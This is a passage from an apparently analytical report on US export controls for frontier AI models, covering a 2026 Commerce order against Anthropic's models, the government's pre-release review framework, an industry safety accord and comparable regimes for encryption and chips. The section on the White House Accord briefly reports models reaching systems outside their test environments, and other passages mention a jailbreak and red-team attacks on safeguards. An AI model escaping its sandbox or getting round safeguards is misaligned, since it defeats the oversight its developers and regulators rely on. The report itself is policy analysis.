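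Lutnick did not cite 4E091 in June. It would have been of little use to him because it did not cover hosted access, and because its exclusion and exception would have protected Anthropic's permanent staff and many companies in allied countries. Anthropic could not have used AIA to get round his letter either, because AIA lifted the requirement attached to the list, not one imposed under section 744.22.

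BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign data centres that supply computing to companies based in China and other listed places. The new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, confirmed that BIS had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed 4E091 and several licence exceptions, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips. The firm's list of changes includes no new control on weights.

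Model weights are now classified as EAR99 unless another entry describes them. A US developer can generally send them to a company in India without a licence, although embargoes and the controls on forbidden end users still apply. The Mumbai bank could therefore receive a complete copy of an advanced model, an export for which BIS would have presumptively refused a licence under the 2025 rule. In June 2026, Commerce stopped the same bank from querying Fable 5. Both kinds of access are now open only because BIS has not sent another letter restricting them.

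### What a developer can ask for now

BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* covers three kinds of request. The fourth route in the table, a negotiated letter, has no published procedure.

| Route | Time | What the developer gains | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Up to 90 days, not counting pauses | The transactions in the licence are lawful | Refusal is likely under section 744.22; BIS can revoke a licence without notice |
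| Classification request | 14 days | BIS's view on whether an item is on the control list | A letter can cover unlisted items |
| Advisory opinion | 30 days | BIS's reading of a rule on stated facts | BIS can still send a letter |
| Negotiated letter | No deadline; in June 2026, 14 days for some users of Mythos 5 and 18 for everyone | Commerce narrows or withdraws the licence requirement | Commerce can restore it |

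A licence gives the firmest protection, but it suits forty named foreign engineers or a single corporate customer much better than the general public. Licensing is also slow for a service that is already running. BIS and the other departments can take 39 days just to sort an application and make their first recommendations, more than twice as long as the June order lasted.

A classification request was more useful while 4E091 existed, because a developer could ask whether its model qualified for the exemption for models no stronger than the best open ones. BIS would now probably classify most weights as EAR99. That classification protects the developer from a mistake about the Commerce Control List, but section 744.22 also covers EAR99 items.

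An advisory opinion could address the more valuable question of whether foreign customers' prompts and a model's answers are exports. A favourable reply would help show that the developer had not broken the rules wilfully. But it would offer little protection against a change of policy, since BIS's three cloud opinions did not deter Lutnick. A developer might also hesitate to ask, because an unfavourable reply would leave it worse off.

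Negotiation is the only one of these routes known to have restored access to a frontier model. It produced the exemption letter of June 26 and the withdrawal four days later, both much faster than the licensing timetable. But developers have no right to a negotiation, there is no published standard for them to meet, and Commerce has no deadline to answer.

The American AI Exports Program adds no route to permission. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to promote packages of US chips, models and applications abroad with federal loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order requires each package to comply with US export controls and contains no licence exception for models. Commerce might view favourably a licence application from a company it had already chosen to promote, but the company would still have to apply.

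### Was the June 12 order a prohibition?

The order was formally a licence requirement, but it effectively prohibited foreign use of the two models. It also stopped American use because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in time.

The order invited applications, and BIS could still have approved one despite the presumption of denial. Anthropic might have had a reasonable case for its own engineers, because it needed them to repair the safeguards. There is no public sign that it applied, so nobody knows how BIS would have treated even that request.

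But Anthropic had little prospect of a licence. Commerce had published no criteria for overcoming the presumption, and a decision could take three months, but the requirement took effect immediately. Lutnick reportedly said that taking the models offline was the point, which suggests he did not expect licensing to keep them running.

The AI Diffusion Rule also included a worldwide licence requirement and a presumption of denial, so those features alone do not explain why the June order was so much harsher.

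| | AI Diffusion Rule | June 12 order |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Exports of closed models' weights above a computing threshold | Any export of two named models, including foreign use of the hosted service |
| Who had to comply | Any exporter of covered weights | Anthropic |
| Time to prepare | Four months, and a year for the security standards | None |
| Foreign staff in the United States | Excluded if permanent employees of a company based in a listed destination | Included |
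| Companies based in close allies | Licence exception, with security conditions | No exception |
| Everyone else | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Under the 2025 rule, a developer could work out in advance which transfers were lawful and plan its business around them. For most foreign customers, the lawful route was the API. The June order closed that route and left only a licence application that was likely to fail. In Commerce's defence, the order was short-lived, and officials may have meant it as an emergency stop while they negotiated. That would explain the lack of a workable licence route, but it would also mean that the order was a temporary ban.

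### A public listing under 0Y521

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which Commerce could identify the technical features that worry it and then publish a control in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items not yet elsewhere on the control list. All developers would then know which models concern the government.

The Y stands for the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. According to the eCFR, Commerce needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments to add an item. They must find that it gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. By contrast, Kessler told Congress that no interagency review preceded the June letter.

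A listing lasts for one year. If BIS has not moved the item to a permanent entry by then, the item becomes EAR99. BIS can extend the listing twice, by a year each time, but only if the government has proposed an international control on the item. BIS can extend it beyond three years only if the head of BIS finds that this serves national security or foreign policy. BIS must publish every extension. The June letter, by contrast, had no expiry date.

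The licensing terms would also be less strict. This category normally requires a licence for every destination except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and BIS reviews applications case by case, considering whether the export could upset a region's military balance. A Canadian company would therefore not need a licence, and a French company would have a real chance of getting one.

The only ordinary licence exception that applies to 0Y521 items is the one for US government agencies and personnel. But BIS can write an exception for a particular item when it lists that item. For an AI model, it could exempt the developer's own staff, or companies that meet a security standard like the one in AIA. BIS could then publish a control and a route to permission on the same day, which it has not done for models since January 2025.

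The method has two weaknesses. AI advances so quickly that a threshold covering only the most dangerous models in January might cover fairly ordinary ones by December. More seriously, a listing determines which items need a licence, but not what counts as exporting them. If BIS listed a model's weights under 0E521, a developer could still argue that a customer in Paris who sends prompts to a server in Virginia never receives the weights.

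## Does government review before release protect a developer from an export order?

BIS has never published a rule that protects developers from an export order if they take agreed precautions with a model. The nearest substitute has been for developers to show the model to the government before release and hope that officials who have tested it will not restrict it later. President Trump gave this practice a formal basis in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic.

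Review gives a developer no legal protection from BIS. Its practical value is harder to judge. Anthropic let the government test its models and still received an export order three days after launch. OpenAI also cooperated, held back its next model when officials asked, and later released it to the public without any known licence requirement.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Some government testing was already under way. The accounting firm EY reports that on May 5 the administration announced voluntary agreements giving CAISI, Commerce's model-testing office, access to several leading developers' models before release. On May 21, Trump declined to sign an earlier version of the executive order. PBS reports that he disliked the text and did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China.

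*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is the version he signed. Much of it concerns the defence of government computer systems, but section 3 deals with new AI models. It applies to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose "advanced cyber capabilities" reach a certain threshold. The Director of the NSA sets this threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. Only hacking ability counts, so a model exceptionally good at designing pathogens would not qualify on that ground.

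The tests are classified, and officials share results with developers only "as appropriate". A developer could work out for itself whether the AI Diffusion Rule covered its model by counting its training operations, but it has to ask the government whether the executive order does.

Trump gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework with developers. Defense was to act through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Under the framework, a developer would be able to:

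- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protection for trade secrets;
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes them as a period before deployment. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public usually gets a model later than the partners do. The order puts no limit on the partner stage.

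The executive order also does not require officials to reach a decision by the end of the 30 days. In ordinary export licensing, a department that misses its deadline is treated as having no objection. The order has no such rule, so a developer that hears nothing cannot assume its model has been cleared.

### The powers the order leaves with BIS

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in "this section" authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A developer might read this as a promise that it will never need permission to release a model.

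The disclaimer only prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing system, and it does not forbid licensing under other laws. Lutnick relied on ECRA and the EAR when he restricted Anthropic's models, and both already provided for licences. Section 5 of the order also preserves any "authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", which includes BIS's authority.

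Section 5 adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Suppose a developer gave the NSA a model for 30 days, fixed every weakness the agency found, and received an "is informed" letter from BIS the next day. The developer could not ask a court to block the letter on the ground that it had followed the executive order. It would have to argue that the letter exceeded BIS's powers under export law, as Legion did in its lawsuit.

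The order does not mention BIS. Commerce has only a consulting role, through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that includes CAISI. A good result from CAISI therefore doesn't bind BIS, although both are part of Commerce. Trump could have told the Commerce Secretary not to restrict a reviewed model unless new facts emerged, but he left the Secretary's discretion unchanged.

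### Two launches in June

Anthropic could not have used the framework for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it launched them on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, when the departments still had more than seven weeks to finish their work. But the company had already done much of what the order describes. US government testers had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Anthropic had discussed with officials which organisations should receive the earlier Mythos Preview.

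Accounts from Anthropic's side differ on whether officials approved the launch or merely raised no objection. Even if officials approved it, their approval protected Anthropic for only three days, and a lack of objection would have given the company even less to rely on.

Cooperation helped Anthropic more after the export order than before it, because cooperating led Commerce to lift the licence requirement. But Anthropic promised the government early access to some future models, and Commerce can reimpose licensing if the company fails to meet its undertakings. So although the executive order treats early review as voluntary, it is now at least partly a condition of Anthropic avoiding a licence requirement.

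While Anthropic's models were still under restriction, the White House asked OpenAI to begin its upcoming launch of GPT-5.6 with a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked a US company to restrict a model before its release. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, two White House offices that do not issue export licences.

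OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. This difference matters because a company that must wait for the government to approve its customers is in a similar position to a licence applicant, while one that only hands over a list may not be.

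The limited release covered all three versions of the model. Sol was the strongest, but OpenAI described the cheaper Terra as competitive with the existing GPT-5.5. A threshold based on hacking ability that covered Terra would probably have covered GPT-5.5 too. Officials may have asked for limits on all three versions for simplicity, or OpenAI may have preferred to launch them together.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. In its announcement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, the company objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

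| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's view before launch | Tests of Fable 5's safeguards | Preview of the models' capabilities and launch plans |
| When officials asked the company to hold back | June 12, after the launch | By June 25, before the launch |
| Company's response | Left the models running until the letter came | Limited the launch |
| Form of the restriction | Licence requirement from Commerce | Request from two White House offices |
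| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody at first; more than 100 institutions for Mythos 5 from June 26 | About 20 companies |
| Length | 18 days | 12 days, up to the reported green light |
| Known protection from a later order | None | None |

OpenAI gained a more orderly launch but lost about two weeks of general sales. No customer lost a working product, because GPT-5.6 had not yet been released to the public. Nothing indicates that BIS required a licence for OpenAI's foreign staff or partners. BIS's letters are usually confidential, though, so the lack of a report doesn't quite prove that OpenAI never received one.

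Both companies allowed review before release, so it cannot explain why the outcomes differed. OpenAI held back when officials asked, while Anthropic kept its models online for several hours and argued that the flaw was minor. But Anthropic also had a reported jailbreak and an existing quarrel with the government, and its models were already in use when officials objected. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most. I think a company gets more practical protection from doing what officials ask than from letting them test its model.

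OpenAI's 12 days may also understate the usual delay. If the government took the full 30 days that the executive order allows and the partner stage then lasted 12 days, the public would wait six weeks. That is still shorter than the 90 days BIS can take to decide a licence application, but a licence, unlike the review, would authorise the exports it described.

### The framework that nobody published

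Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading AI companies at the White House on August 4. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the meeting produced a new voluntary framework and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the framework as the last action required by Trump's June order.

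The executive order outlines what the framework should contain but omits most of what a developer would need to know to rely on it. The public does not know whether officials can ask for more than 30 days, who tells a developer that the review is over, what happens if the agencies disagree, or whether BIS has agreed to take the results into account.

Companies that attended the August meeting may know some of the answers, but a small developer with no contacts in Washington probably knows none of them. It would have to approach the NSA before learning the terms for handing over its most valuable product.

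The departments could publish the deadlines, responsible officials and consequences of a review while keeping their tests of hacking ability secret. Trump had already ordered them to keep the benchmarking process classified. There is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret. If the government published them, developers could train models to pass them, and hostile states would learn which abilities worry US officials most.

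In a coalition letter of September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Trump to release the framework and develop it transparently (ARI, 2026). Several senators had also written to the administration asking for information about it, according to the Center for American Progress. Neither request appears to have led to publication.

Commerce may have privately promised in the framework not to restrict models that pass review. A company that knew of such a promise might take some comfort from it, but the company's foreign customers and investors could not check it, and developers outside the arrangement could not plan around it. A secret promise would fall well short of a safe harbour, because developers have to know a safe harbour's conditions in advance.

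### The White House Accord and its deadlines

By September, the administration had turned its attention to a different danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

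The companies accepted four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the Accord's text. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any risk that they "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them. The Accord is broader in scope than the June executive order because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity.

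The companies had no timetable until December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
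| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The board meeting is the weakest of these commitments. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that the companies "will aim" to hold it by the deadline. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before an auditor had examined any model.

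Companies that sign the Accord get no protection from export orders in return. Trump also signed it, but its reported terms commit only the companies. He called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It leaves room for later laws or regulations, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

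An audit might still help a company trying to avoid or lift an order. In June, a credible outside report might have shortened the argument over how serious the jailbreak was. But the auditors will check whether a company's controls work as intended, while BIS has to ask whether foreign military intelligence might use the model. An auditor could find that a filter blocks nearly every request for attack code without learning anything about who holds the accounts.

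An unfavourable report could even add to a developer's legal risk. If an auditor warned in writing that users in China could easily get round the company's location checks, the company would struggle to deny knowing of the danger. Under the Accord, Commerce does not promise leniency over such a finding if the company then fixes the problem.

### Licence or partnership?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a "de facto" licensing system for frontier models. In its view, the administration's steps together let the President set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when a company may release a model to the public, though no single step amounts to licensing. The threat of an order like the one against Anthropic in June makes voluntary requests hard to refuse. The think tank reports that experts across the political spectrum have described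 the system similarly.

It also calls the June 12 restrictions a stark contradiction of the disclaimer in Trump's executive order. This goes too far as a legal claim, because the disclaimer applies only to section 3, but it is a fair criticism of the policy. Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing for the release of AI models, and ten days later his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence requirement that took two models off the market.

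The centre concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. Its main concern is unchecked discretion. It gives the hypothetical example of the administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect.

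The administration describes its relationship with developers as a partnership. In the executive order, Trump promised to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Basu reports that after the Accord he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Some of the record supports him. Developers had agreed to early testing before Commerce restricted anyone, the White House asked OpenAI for a limited launch without issuing a public order, and both companies' models reached the general public within weeks.

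The critics' description fits June and July 2026 better, though. OpenAI abandoned its planned launch, and the administration then gave it a green light. The think tank infers that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind, which is very likely, although OpenAI has not said so. The July testimony of Kessler, the head of BIS, is better evidence, because Kessler linked the voluntary process in the June executive order to the threat of an export restriction.

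The case is weaker for the months since August. The framework is secret, and there is no public record of officials using it to delay or block a release. Officials may be exercising the same control quietly, or they may have done little more than test models and share the results. The Accord adds little to the charge because it does not require companies to get government approval before a release.

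A formal licensing system would also give developers protections they now lack. BIS must give reasons if it intends to refuse a licence, and a licence makes the exports it covers lawful while it lasts. OpenAI got its green light faster than BIS might have processed an application, but it authorised no exports. If Commerce had sent OpenAI a letter like Anthropic's on July 9, the company would have needed a licence for every foreign user it served.

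## How do other US export rules let verified users in?

BIS already allows foreigners to use a good deal of sensitive technology without reviewing each sale. American companies sell strong encryption and professional hacking tools to most of the world under licence exceptions. A few foreign factories received controlled equipment for years after the US government vetted them once. A newer rule, in force since November 19, 2026, restricts the computing power that data centres supply to Chinese companies and classifies customers by where they are headquartered.

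All four regimes rely mainly on facts that a seller can usually find out, such as a customer's country, business and owners. The June 12 order instead depended on each user's citizenship or immigration status. Even under the older regimes, a company that checks carefully and still gets a fact wrong has little formal protection.

### Encryption

In the early 1990s the United States regulated encryption software as a munition. Companies could usually export only products with short keys, often 40 bits long, which left an attacker with about a trillion keys to try. Browser makers therefore offered a strong version to Americans and a weak one to everyone else. Foreign competitors were soon selling strong encryption, and programmers sued, arguing that the controls restricted their speech. President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's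 in 1996, and in 2000 Commerce let companies sell most retail products abroad after a single technical review.

BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) let sellers of most mass-market products export as soon as they had registered online, instead of waiting 30 days for a review. Sellers had to report their products once a year. BIS has since dropped the registration requirement.

Under the current licence exception, BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, a company with an ordinary encrypted product works out the ECCN itself and can start exporting at once. By February 1, it emails BIS a spreadsheet of the products it classified this way during the previous year. Finished consumer products that meet BIS's mass-market test generally need no report.

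BIS reviews more sensitive products before a company can export them under the exception. These include high-capacity network equipment, unpublished encryption source code, forensic tools, and "network penetration tools" that can attack or disrupt a network. The company files a classification request with detailed technical information. A coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters, also reviews the request. If BIS has not objected within 30 days, the company may go ahead. BIS can pause the 30 days to get more information. A company that doesn't answer BIS's questions within 14 days, or 28 with an extension, can lose the exception for that product.

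Silence therefore works in the encryption company's favour, unlike in the 30-day review of AI models under Executive Order 14409.

The encryption company can ship to most customers in a list of friendly countries, including Germany, Japan and Canada, as soon as it has filed the request. Elsewhere, BIS allows network penetration tools to go only to non-government customers. ENC does not cover the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Cuba and North Korea.

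Exporters of the more sensitive products also report their sales twice a year, with each recipient's name and address, unless the products go to Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom. If the recipient is a reseller, the exporter names the reseller and adds the final customer only if it collected that information. Free, anonymous downloads need no sales report. BIS has accepted that an encryption exporter may not know everyone who ends up with its product. Anthropic is in much the same position when it sells through cloud platforms.

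ENC also lets a US company give encryption items to its foreign employees, contractors and interns for internal work without government review, although the company may not release source code or technology to citizens of the most heavily embargoed countries. Lutnick made no such allowance for Anthropic's foreign engineers until his second letter.

A company needs a new review if it changes the encryption itself, but not for a patch, an upgrade or a change of name. This distinction would be harder to make for an AI model, because further training can change many of its abilities at once.

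The most common honest mistake is probably misclassifying a product. If a company exports a product as ordinary when BIS should have reviewed it, the export is unauthorised, and BIS can fine the company without proving fault. Resellers have a little more protection because BIS lets them rely on the manufacturer's classification.

### Hacking tools

BIS began to control hacking tools as a separate category on March 7, 2022, because they could help with surveillance, espionage or attacks on networks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. The control covers systems and software for creating, delivering and directing programs that break into computers, as well as equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale. Defenders need many of the same tools. For example, a bank may hire testers to try to break into its network to find out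 whether criminals could.

BIS therefore introduced a licence exception for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) together with the control. eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* requires an exporter to establish where the customer is, whether it is a government body, and what it is likely to do with the tool. The exporter does not have to apply for a licence, wait for approval or report its sales.

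Private customers in most countries qualify. Those in China and other countries of concern generally do not, but BIS made exceptions for subsidiaries of US companies, financial firms, insurers and civil health institutions. An American company can therefore sell intrusion-testing software to a hospital in Shanghai without a licence, as long as no other restriction applies. It cannot sell traffic-monitoring equipment to the hospital on the same terms. Private customers in countries of concern can also receive the tools to report a security flaw or respond to an attack.

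BIS is stricter with governments. ACE doesn't cover government customers in Country Group D, a list of places that raise security or weapons concerns. The group includes some US partners as well as China and Russia. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) describes two narrow carve-outs for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Police and courts there can receive the digital traces of an attack on, for example, a bank or hospital. National incident response teams can receive the tools themselves to deal with attacks, report flaws or help an investigation.

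ACE defines a government customer fairly broadly. The definition includes state research institutes, as well as utilities and airports in which a government holds at least 25 per cent of the votes or can appoint most of the board. It excludes civil hospitals, even state-owned ones.

A Chinese engineer at a private company in Boston may work with the tools too, because ACE allows deemed exports to people of most nationalities, excluding citizens of the few most heavily embargoed countries. In June 2026 the same engineer could not have used Fable 5 even to check the company's own software for flaws.

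An exporter loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission. This test fits the worry about Fable 5 better than a nationality test does. It would be more demanding for Anthropic than for a software company, because the provider of a hosted model can monitor the conversation and would more often have reason to know, while a company that sells a program usually cannot see what the buyer does with it.

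An exporter's liability for an honest mistake depends on what the customer lied about. ACE still covers an exporter who had no reason to suspect that a testing firm planned to attack a competitor. ENC applies the same test to network penetration tools. But the limits on government customers apply regardless of what the exporter knew, so a company that unwittingly sold to a front for a Chinese ministry would have exported without a licence and could face a civil fine.

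### Validated end users

A foreign organisation with validated end-user status has passed a US government check, so its suppliers do not need a separate licence for each shipment. The general version of the programme has covered organisations in China and India. According to BIS's *Validated End User Program FAQs*, the organisation or its supplier can apply, and the applicant chooses which facilities to include. The organisation must use the goods for civil purposes only and agree in writing to periodic inspections by US officials.

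A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides which organisations to authorise. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the members must agree unanimously to approve an organisation or add items to its authorisation, but a majority can remove it. BIS originally gave the committee 30 days to decide after a complete application was circulated, not counting time spent waiting for more information.

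After approval, suppliers can ship the approved items to the approved sites. BIS's *Validated End-User Program* presents certainty as a main benefit, since a supplier that needs no licence cannot be refused one. BIS also promises that rejecting an application will not create a new licence requirement or make the organisation ineligible for ordinary licences. An AI developer that asks BIS whether hosted access is an export has no comparable assurance about the effect of an unwelcome answer.

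The paperwork continues after approval. In 2012 BIS proposed that suppliers send the recipient written details of each shipment within seven days, presumably so the recipient would know which goods carried special conditions.

BIS extended the programme to data centres in October 2024 through its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* requires a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a credible plan to meet them. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country's government must give assurances that the technology will be safe, and that BIS may ask for detailed information about the data centre's security, compliance procedures and customers. The operator therefore has to know its customers as well as pass the government's review.

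The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided this status into "universal" and "national" versions. A company with universal status could build data centres in many countries, but it had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between them. If it was headquartered in a close US ally, it could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside a listed group of countries, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026, which probably ended both versions.

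Even a large, established company can lose validated status. In September 2025 BIS announced that on December 31 it would remove three chip plants in China, belonging to Intel, Samsung and SK hynix, from the list. BIS expected their suppliers to file about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). The companies had four months to prepare, and their suppliers could apply for licences before the change, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours.

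A supplier that ships the wrong item, or ships to a site the committee has not approved, has still exported without a licence. But it faces less risk of misjudging the customer, because the government has already vetted that customer. If the customer later misuses the goods, the committee can revoke the customer's status.

### Rented computing power

Until November 2026, US chip controls had a large gap because a Chinese company that could not buy advanced US chips without a licence could often rent access to them in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS's opinions on cloud computing let data centres serve customers in places where the chips could not be sent without a licence.

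Unusually, Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule controls chips used to supply computing power, not the use of AI models. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster explains that if a data centre takes on such customers after it has received its chips, the change of use can itself need a licence.

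A Chinese company that sends prompts to a model running in Virginia does not trigger the rule, because no chip leaves the United States or changes use abroad. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a Chinese company buys an enormous amount of model use from a data centre in Malaysia, since the rule covers "indirect" access to computing power. Even then, the licence would be for the chips, and an ordinary user's prompts would fall far below the threshold.

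#### The threshold and the headquarters test

BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The standard data-centre version of Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

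12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is about 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, a small cluster by the standards of the leading AI companies. At 40 per cent of that speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. The new threshold therefore covers customers much smaller than those training the largest models.

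An operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work between buildings, because BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing they supply to Chinese companies separate from the rest. It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to their combined total. BIS writes of computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests a limit for each customer, while Morrison Foerster describes the total supplied to "companies". The firm advises the industry to comment on the threshold before the consultation closes on January 19, 2027.

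Like Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned companies, the headquarters test applies regardless of the nationality of the people involved. If an American rents 1,000 H100s for the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, the rule covers the data centre.

#### Exclusions and existing services

BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose products and posts for their users, reasoning that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion may be hard to enforce, because a customer could use the same chips to run a recommender system and to train a language model.

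The exclusion for US-headquartered companies belongs to a separate part of the rule. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use the computing power, because it sees a high risk of diversion. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in those countries without a licence if the supplier reports the transactions. The exclusion does not exempt an American company from the control on serving Chinese customers.

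Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Operators must obtain the licence by then, not just apply for it. BIS reviews these applications case by case, and its ordinary procedure can also take 90 days, not counting pauses, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline through no fault of its own.

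#### How far due diligence protects a company

BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. In its summary of the rule, BIS does not specify how many checks are enough or promise immunity to a company that makes them.

BIS had been more specific in January 2026, when it set conditions for licences to send certain advanced chips to China. It required the buyer to screen customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant also had to list remote users who were located, or had a parent company based, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

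Diligence offers some indirect protection under the November rule, because the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time. Suppose a chip exporter examines a data centre's customers, finds no sign of Chinese ownership and ships the chips, but one customer has concealed its parent company. The exporter needed no licence under this control, because it lacked the necessary knowledge. An exporter that avoided asking would be in a much weaker position, since BIS can infer knowledge from deliberate ignorance. The checks can also create a duty to stop, because an exporter that finds a probable Chinese parent can no longer claim ignorance.

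This is still not a safe harbour, because the exporter might have to persuade BIS that its checks were good enough, with no fixed standard to point to. Diligence may also not settle whether earlier deals that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal, because Morrison Foerster finds several contestable assertions about their legality in the rule.

BIS came nearer to a safe harbour in guidance it issued on May 31, 2026 about chips for Chinese-headquartered companies. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centres to stop using or servicing their chips if they otherwise complied with the EAR. The law firm Baker McKenzie discussed this assurance under the heading "Safe Harbor?" and found some comfort in it, but Holland & Knight pointed out that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator. For operators that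 rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, the assurance lasted less than six months before BIS replaced it with a 90-day deadline.

### The four regimes and the June 12 order

The table treats an honest mistake as one made without knowledge or reason to know.

| | Encryption (ENC) | Hacking tools (ACE) | Validated end users | Remote-computing rule | June 12 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
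| What BIS controls | Encryption products, software and technology | Intrusion and internet-surveillance tools | Approved items going to approved sites | Advanced chips in data centres serving Chinese and certain other companies | Foreign access to two named AI models |
| What somebody checks | The product's function; the customer's country and government links | Country, type of customer, likely misuse | The recipient's record, security and civil use | Customers' headquarters, parents and computing volume | Each user's citizenship or immigration status |
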